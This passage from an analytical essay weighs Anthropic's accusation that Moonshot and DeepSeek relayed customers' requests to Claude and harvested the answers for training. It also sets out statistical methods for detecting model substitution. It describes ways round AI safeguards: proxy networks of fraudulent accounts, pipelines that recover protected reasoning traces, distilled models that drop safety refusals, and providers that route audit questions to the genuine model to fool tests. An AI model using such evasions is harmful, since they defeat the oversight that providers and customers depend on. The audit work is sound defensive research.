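By the same calculation, Moonshot's 300,000 relayed requests would come to only 3 to 7.5 billion tokens, well under half of the Olmo dataset. If Moonshot relayed them to collect training data, it presumably wanted the exchanges for their quality, since it had other ways to get quantity.

Independent laboratories may have the most to gain from such data. Kevin Xu, who writes the blog Interconnected (unrelated to Interconnects), thinks losing access to American models would temporarily set back some Chinese laboratories. He thinks it would hurt independent ones more than large technology companies with their own data, such as Xiaomi, which has usage data from its devices. Moonshot and DeepSeek are both independent, and the data they get from customers is mainly conversations with their models.

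Anthropic's other claim is about safety. In February it wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using Claude for bioweapons or cyberattacks. By September it said outright that safeguards do not transfer. It also said that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. The training formula makes the loss of safeguards plausible, because a student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its data includes refusals, and a collection of coding sessions has few. Some of Anthropic's protections are also separate programs that screen requests, and training on Claude's answers would not reproduce them. Still, a company that distils Claude can add its own safeguards, so the claim gives little evidence of how safe Kimi or DeepSeek's models are in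 practice.

### What the relayed answers would have cost

Judging by prices alone, relaying requests to Claude looks unprofitable. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), effective 27 May, lists Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Kimi K2.6 sold for about $0.55 to $0.75 for input and $2.65 to $3.50 for output, depending on the tier and provider.

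Anthropic does not give the length of the relayed requests, so the table below uses three assumed lengths. The first two add up to the ends of Lambert's range, and the last represents a request late in a coding session, when the harness resends a long history. All the calculations treat the 300,000 requests as Opus requests and use the higher Kimi prices.

| Tokens per request | Opus at list price | Opus at a tenth of list price | What Kimi K2.6 customers would have paid |
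|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 in, 1,000 out | $21,000 | $2,100 | $3,100 |
| 23,000 in, 2,000 out | $49,500 | $4,950 | $7,300 |
| 100,000 in, 2,000 out | $165,000 | $16,500 | $24,600 |

At list price, Moonshot would have paid nearly seven times what it charged. Discounts for repeated text could narrow the gap, since each request in a coding session repeats most of the one before. For these models, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has recently stored. If nine-tenths of the input in the last row qualified, the bill would fall from $165,000 to about $47,000. But a network that spread each session over many accounts would lose much of this saving. ChinaTalk says that proxy services' customers lose it this way when accounts are rotated frequently.

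Through a proxy charging a tenth of the list price, which ChinaTalk describes as a common rate in China, Opus would have cost Moonshot less than its customers were paying for Kimi. Some sellers charge a twentieth. Part of the discount has fairly mundane causes. ChinaTalk describes sellers who collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, or who divide one $200 monthly subscription among several users because the subscription allows far more use than $200 would buy through the API.

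Stolen cards and API keys lower the proxy operator's cost further, to almost nothing. The bill for a stolen key goes to its owner. A charge on a stolen card falls on the cardholder or, once the cardholder disputes it, on the bank or Anthropic. Anthropic does not say how many accounts in Moonshot's network depended on stolen cards or keys, or what Moonshot paid for access, so the cost could be anywhere from a few hundred dollars to well over a hundred thousand.

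Even the largest of these sums is small for a company that trains frontier models. At between 7 and 55 cents each, 300,000 answers would be cheap training data, since the usual alternative is to pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* suggests that Chinese laboratories prefer models to human experts because models cost less. Cost is therefore no argument against the training-data motive or, at proxy prices, against the other two.

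### Better answers for some customers

Moonshot and DeepSeek may instead have wanted to impress people. Programmers who use Claude Code would be a sensible choice, because many of them know how Claude performs and could easily switch back to it. Before K3, Moonshot's models were known more for good value than for handling the hardest work. DoorDash's chief technology officer said in July that the company gave "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to Fortune. Using Opus to answer the difficult requests could have kept customers who would otherwise have left.

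The launch of K3 weakens this explanation for the second half of July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above the standard version of Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. A general ranking doesn't show which model is better at long coding tasks, but Moonshot would have had less reason to replace K3's answers with those of a model that users rated lower. This objection doesn't apply if the ten days came before K3's launch.

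Wanting to satisfy customers doesn't easily explain what the companies allegedly did with Claude's answers afterwards. A company with only that aim could have returned the answers and deleted them. Anthropic says both companies saved exchanges and built pipelines to extract the reasoning, which is useless to the customer but valuable for training. It says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the relayed exchanges, so some may have served only to answer customers. But Anthropic couldn't see Moonshot's storage directly and would have learned of a saved exchange mainly when Moonshot sent part of it back, so Moonshot may have saved many more than Anthropic detected.

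### Too little computing power

Moonshot was short of chips. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said early in 2026 that the company could not simply scale up its computing power, Fortune reports. In July, a few days after K3's launch, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because demand had strained its capacity, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026). A company in that position might well send its excess requests elsewhere, and coding sessions would be among the most useful to send because of their long histories.

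Relaying requests to Claude would probably have done little to ease a shortage of computing power at Moonshot. Its 300,000 requests over ten days amount to about one every three seconds. The Next Web mentions Moonshot getting 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips from Alibaba, and that load would occupy only a small part of such a supply. Relaying might still have helped if Moonshot used it only in the busiest hours, or if Anthropic left out other, larger episodes. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests DeepSeek relayed, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

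Scarce chips could also matter indirectly, by giving a company a reason to want Claude's answers as training data. Producing synthetic data with one's own model takes a great deal of computing power, and Interconnects describes a rival's API as a shortcut to more of it, far easier to arrange than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. A company that relays a request can use the same answer for the customer and for training. This combination fits Anthropic's account better than overflow alone, because it explains why the companies saved the exchanges and why DeepSeek picked out coding sessions.

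Anthropic has records that could further distinguish these explanations. Overflow traffic would peak when Moonshot's servers were busiest. Requests that Moonshot chose for their difficulty would be harder than Kimi's usual traffic. If Moonshot was collecting training data, the requests would more likely form complete sessions and arrive at a steady rate. Anthropic has not published the dates of the ten days or the hours the requests arrived.

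## How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic has published conclusions drawn from its server records, but not the records themselves. Its accusation also combines five claims, some of which those records could settle much more easily than others. The grades in this table assume that Anthropic describes its records honestly:

| Claim | What Anthropic can see | What it has to infer | What it has published | Support |
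|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requests reached Claude | Requests, answers, accounts and times | Almost nothing | Totals and account numbers | Very strong |
| They came from real customers of Moonshot or DeepSeek | The text of the requests | Which service the writer was using | Descriptions of five cases | Strong for real users, moderate for whose customers they were |
| The companies sent them | Data about the proxy's accounts | Who was behind the proxy | "High confidence", with few reasons | Fairly strong |
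| Customers received Claude's answers | Later requests in the same session | What reached the customer | A plain statement for Moonshot, a heading for DeepSeek | Moderate for Moonshot, weaker for DeepSeek |
| The companies trained on the exchanges | Attempts to recover Claude's reasoning | What happened on the companies' own machines | A description of the method | Strong for collection, moderate for training |

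### From the requests to the companies

Anthropic is almost certainly right that it received the requests, because its own servers answered them. If anything, its count may be too low, because senders can hide requests. In a separate case, Anthropic describes a platform for virus researchers that did this by using a service that doesn't retain customers' text.

The content of the requests is good evidence that real people wrote them. They contained surveillance footage, internal code and working passwords, and a laboratory writing artificial prompts would have no reason to include other companies' passwords. (Anthropic doesn't say how it knew that they worked. It may have seen them succeed, since a coding harness sends back the result of each command.)

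It is harder to show that these people were using Kimi or DeepSeek. Some harnesses put the name of the chosen model in the standing instructions, so the requests may have named the service. Anthropic writes about what users "thought" they were using, which suggests it saw evidence of this kind, but it doesn't describe that evidence.

The link to the companies is even harder to establish, because the requests came through a proxy service. The names, payment cards and network addresses on the accounts would normally lead to the proxy. Anthropic explained more about how it identifies the companies behind such accounts in February, when it accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distillation. It said it had compared network addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. It said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior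 Moonshot staff and, in DeepSeek's case, led to specific researchers. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. For MiniMax, Anthropic could compare the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

Anthropic gives fewer details in September. It says it uses metadata and irregular activity to find proxy accounts, then tries to attribute the activity to a particular organisation. It links the distillation campaigns to specific laboratories with "high confidence", but doesn't define the phrase or say what evidence it used to identify Moonshot and DeepSeek this time. The February matches show that Anthropic can identify people inside both companies, but they concern earlier campaigns. Anthropic also gave the laboratories a reason to remove identifying details from later requests when it published its methods.

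Anthropic can't identify a laboratory from an account alone, because several laboratories can use the same proxy network and, as Anthropic said in February, share it with unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore has to attribute individual requests or groups of requests. It can do this at least sometimes, since it counted more than a dozen unrelated customers behind one reseller's account.

The thinking signatures may provide a better link, because each one refers to a particular reasoning trace. If a signature that Anthropic issued in answer to a customer's request later appeared in a session designed to recover the trace, whoever ran that session had a copy of the earlier answer, regardless of the network addresses and payment cards involved. Anthropic says that Moonshot's pipeline worked on "saved relayed exchanges", and matching signatures would be an obvious way for Anthropic to know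 that. But a match would prove only that Moonshot had the exchanges, not that it had relayed the requests. SenseTime allegedly bought its transcripts from data vendors, and Moonshot could have done the same.

The most revealing detail in Anthropic's account is its claim that DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs of a coding harness and tagged the users. This would have happened on DeepSeek's servers, which Anthropic can't see. The tags may still have been attached to the relayed requests, or Anthropic may have noticed that all of the requests came from harnesses and inferred the rest. DeepSeek's engineers may also have used Claude to write or repair the routing software, which would have shown Anthropic the code. The September report describes similar cases elsewhere. Claude wrote much of the code that the virus researchers' platform used to send biology questions to more permissive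 models, and Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal infrastructure. Anthropic doesn't say that it saw DeepSeek's routing code, which would be the best evidence in the case.

For some other cases, Anthropic publishes details that outsiders can check. Its account of the Chinese dating-app network lists domains, a network address and the names of app packages. It gives nothing similar for Moonshot or DeepSeek. Anthropic has good reasons for caution, since the requests contain customers' secrets, and technical details could help the laboratories avoid detection. But publishing the dates of Moonshot's ten days seems unlikely to expose secrets or help anyone avoid detection. In February, Anthropic said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it mostly described the evidence rather than releasing it.

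### Did customers receive Claude's answers?

Anthropic knows what it sent to the proxy's accounts, but it can't see what Kimi customers received. Coding sessions could still give it good indirect evidence, because the coding tool resends the conversation, including earlier replies, with every request.

By comparing successive requests, Anthropic could often tell whether Moonshot was relaying Claude's answers or replaying saved conversations. Suppose Claude responds to the programmer's failing test by telling the harness to open a file called totals.py. If Moonshot relays that answer, the harness opens the file, and the next request contains both Claude's instruction and the file's contents. If Moonshot is replaying a saved conversation, the next request follows from what Kimi did at the time, regardless of Claude's answer.

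This check doesn't work for a single question with a single answer, and a laboratory could imitate a live session by rebuilding the programmer's environment, as Xiaomi allegedly did. But that would be difficult if the session depended on another company's live database.

Anthropic doesn't say that it made this comparison. But it distinguishes Xiaomi's replaying from the other two companies' relaying, so it presumably looked for, and could recognise, signs that customers had received Claude's answers. That makes its plain statement about Moonshot more credible.

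The public evidence is weaker for DeepSeek, because Anthropic states only in the case's heading that customers received Claude's answers. Anthropic's private evidence could be as good as for Moonshot, or better, because all the relayed DeepSeek requests it describes came from coding harnesses, where successive requests are most informative.

### Did the companies train on the exchanges?

The pipelines for recovering Claude's reasoning traces are strong evidence that both companies were collecting training data. Anthropic could observe the recovery attempts directly because they involved further requests to Claude.

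Moonshot and DeepSeek would have done any training on their own machines. Anthropic sometimes learns about training because laboratories use Claude to help run it. It says SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs, and it names three versions of Qwen that it says Alibaba trained with Claude's reasoning. It does not report that Moonshot or DeepSeek used Claude to run training, and it names no model that either company trained on the exchanges.

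Training code or internal documents could prove distillation, and Anthropic may well have seen some at SenseTime. TMTPost's opinion piece of 18 September, *Anthropic之恶* ("The evil of Anthropic"), therefore goes too far in arguing that nobody can prove or disprove it. For Moonshot and DeepSeek, though, it is still an inference that they trained models on the data they collected. The inference is reasonable, because a company is unlikely to build a pipeline for training data and then leave the data unused, but some of the data may have failed quality checks or gone only into experiments.

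### What "silently" could mean

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers, but it often writes more confidently than that. In its general account, it says laboratories rerouted requests "without the knowledge or permission" of users, and it says one technology company using DeepSeek was "almost certainly" unaware.

Anthropic says that Moonshot "silently" forwarded requests, which may mean only that nothing in the answer or on the screen revealed the switch. In that case, Moonshot could still have given general notice in its terms of service or privacy policy.

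Anthropic considers this unlikely and says the practices probably conflict with privacy laws and the laboratories' own terms, but it doesn't quote the terms. Many online services reserve the right to share data with suppliers. A clause like that might weaken the complaint that Moonshot passed on customers' data, depending on its wording and the law, but it wouldn't tell someone who had chosen Kimi that Claude might answer. Moonshot also had a reason not to name Anthropic, since doing so would have revealed that it was breaking Anthropic's ban.

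In its documentation, DeepSeek tells developers which DeepSeek model will respond if their software requests a Claude model. A similarly clear notice about requests going to Claude would largely rebut the charge of deception, but a general clause about suppliers would not.

### Could something else explain the traffic?

The most serious alternative explanation is that someone else was posing as Kimi or DeepSeek. A dishonest reseller could advertise Kimi, send its customers' requests to Claude through a proxy, and sell the exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic would see requests from people who believed they were using Kimi, and later see Moonshot extracting reasoning traces from the same exchanges, even though Moonshot had never relayed a request.

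Prices make this explanation less likely for DeepSeek. Fortune reported in July that DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87 per million output tokens. Even at a twentieth of the list price, about the cheapest rate proxies charge, the same amount of Opus output would have cost $1.25. A reseller matching DeepSeek's price would have lost money on output unless it used stolen access or made up the loss by selling the transcripts. But a fake Kimi service could have made a large profit by passing off discounted Opus output as Kimi K3, which sold for $15 per million output tokens. That was possible only after K3 launched in mid-July, since the older Kimi K2.6 sold for about $3 and left little margin.

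The reseller explanation also has to account for Anthropic's statement that DeepSeek sorted its users by harness. A reseller could do this too, but would have less reason to, because it would want to send every customer to the same cheap supply. If resellers were responsible, Anthropic would also have made the same mistake about two companies. I still wouldn't rule out the reseller explanation for Moonshot, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows that the requests passed through Moonshot's servers.

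Anthropic might also have mistaken replaying for relaying, and readers have interpreted its wording differently. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) presents the accusation as one of replaying, in which the laboratories fed users' conversations with Chinese models into Claude and trained on the replies. The volume of traffic doesn't distinguish the two practices, since Moonshot's relaying averaged about 30,000 requests a day and Xiaomi's replaying about 20,000. But Anthropic drew the distinction when it described Xiaomi, so it seems unlikely to have missed it for Moonshot. The published details about DeepSeek fit almost as well with a company that sent live requests to Claude but returned its own model's answers.

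A third possibility is that the companies were running a limited test. Companies often compare models by giving a small share of users a different one, and Anthropic's statement that DeepSeek relayed requests from "selected" users is consistent with this. Moonshot's 300,000 requests are far more than a simple quality comparison would need, although a trial on live traffic can grow large quickly. Any test must have included customers, because the people Anthropic describes include an engineer at a state-owned company and an IT operator handling Russian defence data. This explanation might change the account of why the practice began and how long it lasted, but customers' data would still have gone to Anthropic.

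### What Moonshot and DeepSeek have said

Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had commented publicly by 22 September, according to Stan (2026) in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to 林 (2026) in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Alibaba, by contrast, denied wrongdoing, according to TMTPost.

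The two companies' silence is weak evidence for Anthropic's report. A company that had never sent a customer's request to Claude could easily have said so, and would have benefited from saying it. A false denial would be risky, because Anthropic could respond by publishing some of its records. But both companies had also been silent when TechInformed covered the February accusations, which did not involve relaying. By late September, they had a further reason to say nothing in public, because China's internet regulator was questioning staff at both.

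The Chinese government has been more outspoken, but about distillation, not about whether Moonshot or DeepSeek answered customers with Claude. Before Anthropic's September report, the commerce ministry rejected American claims that Moonshot had distilled US models to build Kimi K3. The research centre CSET, which translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, notes that the ministry denied the distillation while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. Caixin quotes the ministry as saying that US officials' accusations have no basis in fact or law.

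### Anthropic's interests

Anthropic benefits if people believe the accusation. Moonshot and DeepSeek sell competing models at lower prices, and a customer impressed by Kimi may now wonder whether Claude wrote the answer. Anthropic also has a policy interest. In February it argued that distillation makes export controls on advanced chips look less effective than they are, because observers credit Chinese laboratories with progress that partly came from American models.

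TMTPost adds that Anthropic confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing in June and argues that the company uses safety to weaken competitors and raise its own value. It also criticises Anthropic for taking its complaints to Congress and the public instead of a court. The second criticism is a fair point about the evidence, since in a lawsuit the accused companies could demand the records and challenge them.

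A false accusation would hurt Anthropic, especially when it is about to ask investors for money. Moonshot and DeepSeek have their own logs, and the Chinese regulator can demand to see them, so Anthropic could not be sure of controlling what became public.

The accusation is also embarrassing for Anthropic. It had to admit that thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its checks, that its protection for reasoning traces failed, and that it had received secrets from people who never chose to deal with the company. TMTPost uses the last point against Anthropic, saying that the detailed descriptions of users' conversations show how much it knows about what people type. According to TMTPost, Anthropic says that automated classifiers do the monitoring, not people reading conversations.

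Anthropic's interests are a good reason to distrust its emphasis. For example, it calls every kind of collection "attacks" and gives prominence to totals that provide little evidence about relaying. Its interests are a much weaker reason to think it invented the traffic, and an honest mistake about who sent the requests is more plausible.

### Who could check

TMTPost says no independent third party has verified Anthropic's figures. In February, Anthropic said industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms and corroborated some of its attributions. It reports no such corroboration for the relaying in September. Another AI company could corroborate the relaying only if Moonshot or DeepSeek had sent it requests too, or if it had information about the same proxy network.

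News stories add little evidence because most of them rely on Anthropic's report. The Information attributes its account of the regulator's investigation to people with knowledge of the matter. The investigation shows that Chinese officials took the accusation seriously, but it is still open and doesn't establish that the accusation is true.

Customers may have better evidence. Someone who used Kimi in a coding harness during the ten days may still have the session saved on their computer. If a long answer in that session matched one in Anthropic's records word for word, the match would be very hard to explain except by relaying, since even the same model rarely writes a long answer identically twice. A routing service that kept its customers' text could make the same comparison.

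Anthropic could allow such checks without revealing anyone's secrets by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the text, for each relayed answer. Identical texts produce identical codes, but nobody could practically reconstruct a long answer from its code. Customers could compute the codes for their own saved answers, and a match would confirm relaying. Finding no match would prove little, because Moonshot or the harness might have changed the formatting, and even one extra space produces a different code.

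## Can a customer tell which model is answering?

A customer can almost never tell from a single answer which model wrote it. With many answers, a customer can often detect a switch, but only if a genuine copy of the advertised model is available for comparison and the company handles test requests the same way as other requests. Researchers call this switch model substitution, and most of their work concerns services that save money by using a cheaper model than advertised. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used a more expensive one, so a test that looks for a drop in quality would probably miss it.

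### Asking the model its name

In July 2026, within days of Kimi K3's launch, users reported that it called itself Claude. GenK's *Kimi K3 của Trung Quốc bất ngờ tự nhận là Claude* (2026), a Vietnamese news story, treated this as grounds for suspecting distillation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, gives better evidence than users' screenshots. Its experimenters asked K3 who it was ten times on 17 July, with no standing instructions. It answered "Kimi" six times and "Claude" four times. When they repeated the test on 20 July, it answered "Kimi" all ten times, which suggests that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

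Four answers in ten might look like a service that relays 40% of its requests. But a model's answer to "who are you?" depends on its training text. If that text contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude, the model may do the same, whether the conversations came from the web or from distillation. The post also describes a separate study in which K3 produced dated version names for Claude that the real Claude models never give for themselves. And K3 didn't write much like Claude. In questions that tempted the model to lie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers, and K3 in 11%. (The comparison was with Sonnet, whereas Anthropic says most relayed requests went to Opus.)

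Many models sometimes get their own names wrong. Another LessWrong post, *who do llms self identify as*, describes a test that put short identity questions to 190 models in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave another model's name at least once, although the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. When asked in Chinese which company had developed it, a Claude model said it was Qwen, developed by Alibaba. Another Claude answer, in Russian, was "DeepSeek-V3". No one takes these answers as evidence that Anthropic relays requests to Alibaba or DeepSeek. In an earlier survey of 102 models, *some models don't identify with their official name*, Kimi K2.5 gave another name 39% of the time, one of the highest rates.

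The right name is equally weak evidence of which model is answering. The experimenters who tested K3 added "you are Kimi" to the standing instructions of six other models, and all six, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, called themselves Kimi ten times out of ten. A company that relayed requests to Claude could add the same line. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that an instruction to be Meta's Llama made several models much harder to identify by asking.

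Politically sensitive questions are of limited use for telling the models apart, even though Chinese models often avoid subjects that Claude will discuss. Moonshot's API rejected 40 of 48 such requests before they reached any model, according to the post on K3. For those requests, a customer would see the same error message whichever model was behind the filter.

### Comparing answers with a genuine copy

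When a model's weights are public, a customer can run a genuine copy and compare its answers with the company's. The comparison has to be statistical because the answers won't match word for word. A model picks each token partly at random, and even with the randomness switched off, Cai and colleagues never got exactly the same text from commercial services as from their own copies in 100 requests.

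Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used version. Their main experiments took 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each source. The test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. It then combines the averages:

`D = M(copy, copy) + M(service, service) − 2 × M(copy, service)`

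M is the average number of positions at which two different answers match, with the answers taken from the sources in brackets. Suppose the copy's answers match one another at 12 positions on average, the service's answers match one another at 14, and answers from the two sources match each other at 9. Then D is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sources run the same model in the same way, D should be close to zero. To see how large D could be by chance, the test can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time. It flags the service if the real D is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

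The test caught every complete swap between different models, except some within the Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters. It had a median detection rate of 77.4% for subtler changes such as quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11, for less than a dollar per audit. A flag shows only that the answers differ from the copy's. The test doesn't identify whether the cause is quantisation, a different setting or another model.

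The test is much weaker when a company switches only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with answers from a quantised version, the test did no better than chance. Claude should differ more from Kimi than a quantised Kimi would, but the older test can also miss a switch to a different model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced up to a quarter of a Qwen model's answers with answers from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the older test detected nothing with 200 requests. They had set its threshold high enough to allow for the different ways honest services run the same model.

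Their own method examines each answer separately. It runs the advertised model on the text that the service returned and measures how surprising the model finds it:

`z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t v_t)`

Here s_t is the surprise at the token in position t, measured by −log p as in the distillation example. H_t and v_t are the mean and variance of the surprise at that position under the model's predictions. An answer from the advertised model should score near zero, while another model's answer is likely to contain tokens that raise the score.

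An honest service may use a different temperature (the setting that controls randomness) or other unusual settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The method therefore first finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the service if it has more of these answers than a genuine copy produces under a range of ordinary settings.

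The table gives the chance of detection with 200 requests. The ranges cover short and long answers.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 5% of requests switched | 10% switched | 25% switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76–94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56–96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous Qwen release, from an outside host | 9–19% | 33–69% | 73–98% |
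| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous Qwen release, from its developer | 0–11% | 0–42% | 7–78% |

The false-alarm rate was at most 7% on each of 26 honest services. Claude and Kimi come from different developers, so their case should be closer to the first two rows. But training on Claude's answers could have made Kimi harder to distinguish from Claude.

The method can also flag an honest service. One service openly added its own standing instructions to customers' requests, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 27% when the researchers left certain settings that discourage repetition out of their calibration. So a flag on Moonshot's own service would need further investigation.

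Customers could have used this method on Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 throughout the period Anthropic describes, although both models are much larger than those in these experiments and would need far more hardware. They could not use it on K3 until 27 July, but the method needs only the request and the returned text, so a customer who saved K3's answers from its first eleven days could score them now. However, K3 writes a reasoning trace before each answer, and its API offered no way to turn this off. If an answer is scored without its trace, it may look more surprising than it should, even if it is genuine.

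### Recognising a model by its habits

Fingerprinting compares an unknown model's answers with those of known models to find the closest match. The tool LLMmap does this by sending a short list of chosen questions, converting the answers into numbers and finding the known model whose numbers are closest. *Real Money, Fake Models* used it on 24 services from three resellers. Eleven failed, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. Two services that advertised GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, LLMmap was right 96% of the time, with false alarms in 3% of tests on honest services. Gao and colleagues' test was right 88% of the time in the same trial and missed 19% of the substitutions.

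Other tools look for different patterns in a model's answers. *KBF* (2026) asks for facts near the limit of a model's knowledge, where consistent mistakes are as useful as correct answers for identifying it. It detected all 155 substitutions that its researchers judged economically relevant and flagged none of 16 honest controls. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) asks for random digits or coin tosses, because each model's answers deviate from randomness in their own way.

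These tools can tell whether a reseller's "Kimi" behaves like Moonshot's Kimi, but here Moonshot's own service is under suspicion. The audit of resellers assumed the official APIs were genuine, and *KBF* also compares a reseller with an official API. If Moonshot was relaying some requests to Claude, some of the reference answers would also come from Claude, and a reseller that forwarded every request to Moonshot would still pass the test. Any tool that checks other companies' copies of Kimi against Moonshot's API would have the same problem. Building the reference from Kimi's public weights avoids this problem.

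Before K3's weights were public, an outsider could have compared its answers with Claude's, but a close match could have meant either that Moonshot was relaying requests to Claude or that it had trained K3 on Claude's answers. Without a copy known to be K3, nobody outside Moonshot could measure how often K3's own answers resembled Claude's.

Response times and token counts can also give clues. Relaying a request through a proxy adds a delay, but so does a busy server. Token counts may be more useful. The survey of 190 models used them to find services with hidden instructions, because a request consisting only of "hi" should use no more than about ten tokens. Claude and Kimi divide text into tokens differently, and anyone can download Kimi's tokenizer. If a company passed on Claude's count for an answer, the customer could recount the tokens with Kimi's tokenizer and find a mismatch, though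 a careful company would replace the count.

An API may also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues regard these as the strongest evidence available without special hardware. In March 2025, DeepSeek's API offered them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, while Anthropic's offered none. A company relaying requests to Claude at that time would have had no real log probabilities to return with Claude's answers. But it could have used its own model whenever a customer asked for log probabilities, so correct ones would show only that those particular requests weren't relayed.

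### How many requests does it take to detect partial relaying?

Suppose a test flags Claude's answers at rate t and the genuine model's answers at rate f, and the company relays a share e of requests at random. The service's overall flagged share is then:

`f + e(t − f)`

Relaying raises the flagged share by e(t − f). To see the rise, the customer needs enough requests for it to stand out from chance variation. If it has to be z standard errors (a measure of that variation), the number of requests is roughly:

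`n = z² f(1 − f) / (e²(t − f)²)`

The table uses a fairly good test that flags 90% of Claude's answers and 5% of the genuine model's, with z set to 3. With exactly n requests, the expected result equals the threshold, so the test succeeds only about half the time. The last column shows how many requests give a 95% chance of success.

| Share relayed | Expected flagged share | Requests from the formula | Requests for a 95% chance |
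|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.3% | 9 | 42 |
| 10% | 13.5% | 59 | 205 |
| 5% | 9.3% | 237 | 710 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 5,900 | 15,000 |

Because the formula squares e, it requires a hundred times as many requests if the share relayed falls tenfold. Most of the difficulty comes from false flags. In 5,900 requests, an honest service would produce about 296 flags, and a service relaying 1% of them would produce about 346.

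The approximation is rough for small numbers. With 59 requests, an honest service would produce about three flags on average, and the threshold, set three standard errors above that average, is eight. The approximation gives a false alarm about once in 740 tests, but the exact calculation gives about once in 110.

Reducing false flags therefore helps more than catching more of Claude's answers. Zhang and colleagues show that if the genuine model almost never triggers the test, a single flag is enough, and the number of requests needed is about ln(1/d) / (e × t), where d is the acceptable chance of missing the relaying. With the same t, a 95% chance of detecting 1% relaying then takes 333 requests instead of 15,000. But to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the test could flag no more than about one in 6,700 of the genuine model's answers.

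Some pairs of real models come close to this. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with commercial models, the typical number of requests needed to distinguish an honest service from a mixed one fell from about 64 to 8 as the share switched rose from 5% to 40%. The number fell eightfold as the share rose eightfold, whereas the formula with e² would predict a 64-fold fall. Their stricter test used 80 requests. When another model answered 30% of them, the test detected the mixture 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs, which the test could not separate well. Some of those were closely related models that may share training data, which could also make Kimi and Claude hard to separate.

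A customer can use the same arithmetic to estimate what share of requests a company relays. If 135 of 1,000 answers are flagged, the share is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. If the customer doesn't know which model is the substitute, t (0.90 here) is unknown, but setting it to 1 gives a minimum for the share. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates the share switched, using a benchmark of 16 models.

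### When the company chooses whose requests to relay

These calculations assume that every request has the same chance of being relayed. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek relayed requests only from selected users of coding harnesses. If a researcher sent test questions from an ordinary script, none would be relayed, so e would be zero and the flagged share would stay at f no matter how many questions the researcher sent. Even 100,000 clean answers would show only that DeepSeek wasn't relaying that researcher's requests.

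Suppose a company selects one in 50 harness users at random and relays half of their requests to Claude. If all users are equally active, only 1% of harness traffic is relayed, but a selected user could detect the relaying with a few dozen requests. An auditor would do better to open many accounts than to send many requests from one. With 149 accounts, the chance that the company selects at least one is 95%. The auditor could send 20 requests from each account, apply the test from the table, and look for any account with at least six flags. This would catch the company about 94% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest company about 5% of the time. It takes roughly 3,000 requests, a fifth of the number needed when relaying is spread evenly over all traffic.

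A company may not select customers at random. If it wants good training data, it might choose people working on large, unusual projects, and the auditor's 149 accounts might all look too ordinary to select. Companies can also recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that spots well-known test questions and sends them to the genuine model. A request for 20 random digits would also look odd in the middle of a programming session.

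Testing through Claude Code or OpenCode would solve part of this problem, because the requests would contain the text that DeepSeek allegedly looked for. The questions could be ordinary programming tasks, ideally in a realistic project. But these tools add lengthy standing instructions that change how every model answers. The auditor would have to run the genuine model through the same tool and measure f again, or risk the kind of false alarm that such instructions caused in Mei and colleagues' experiments.

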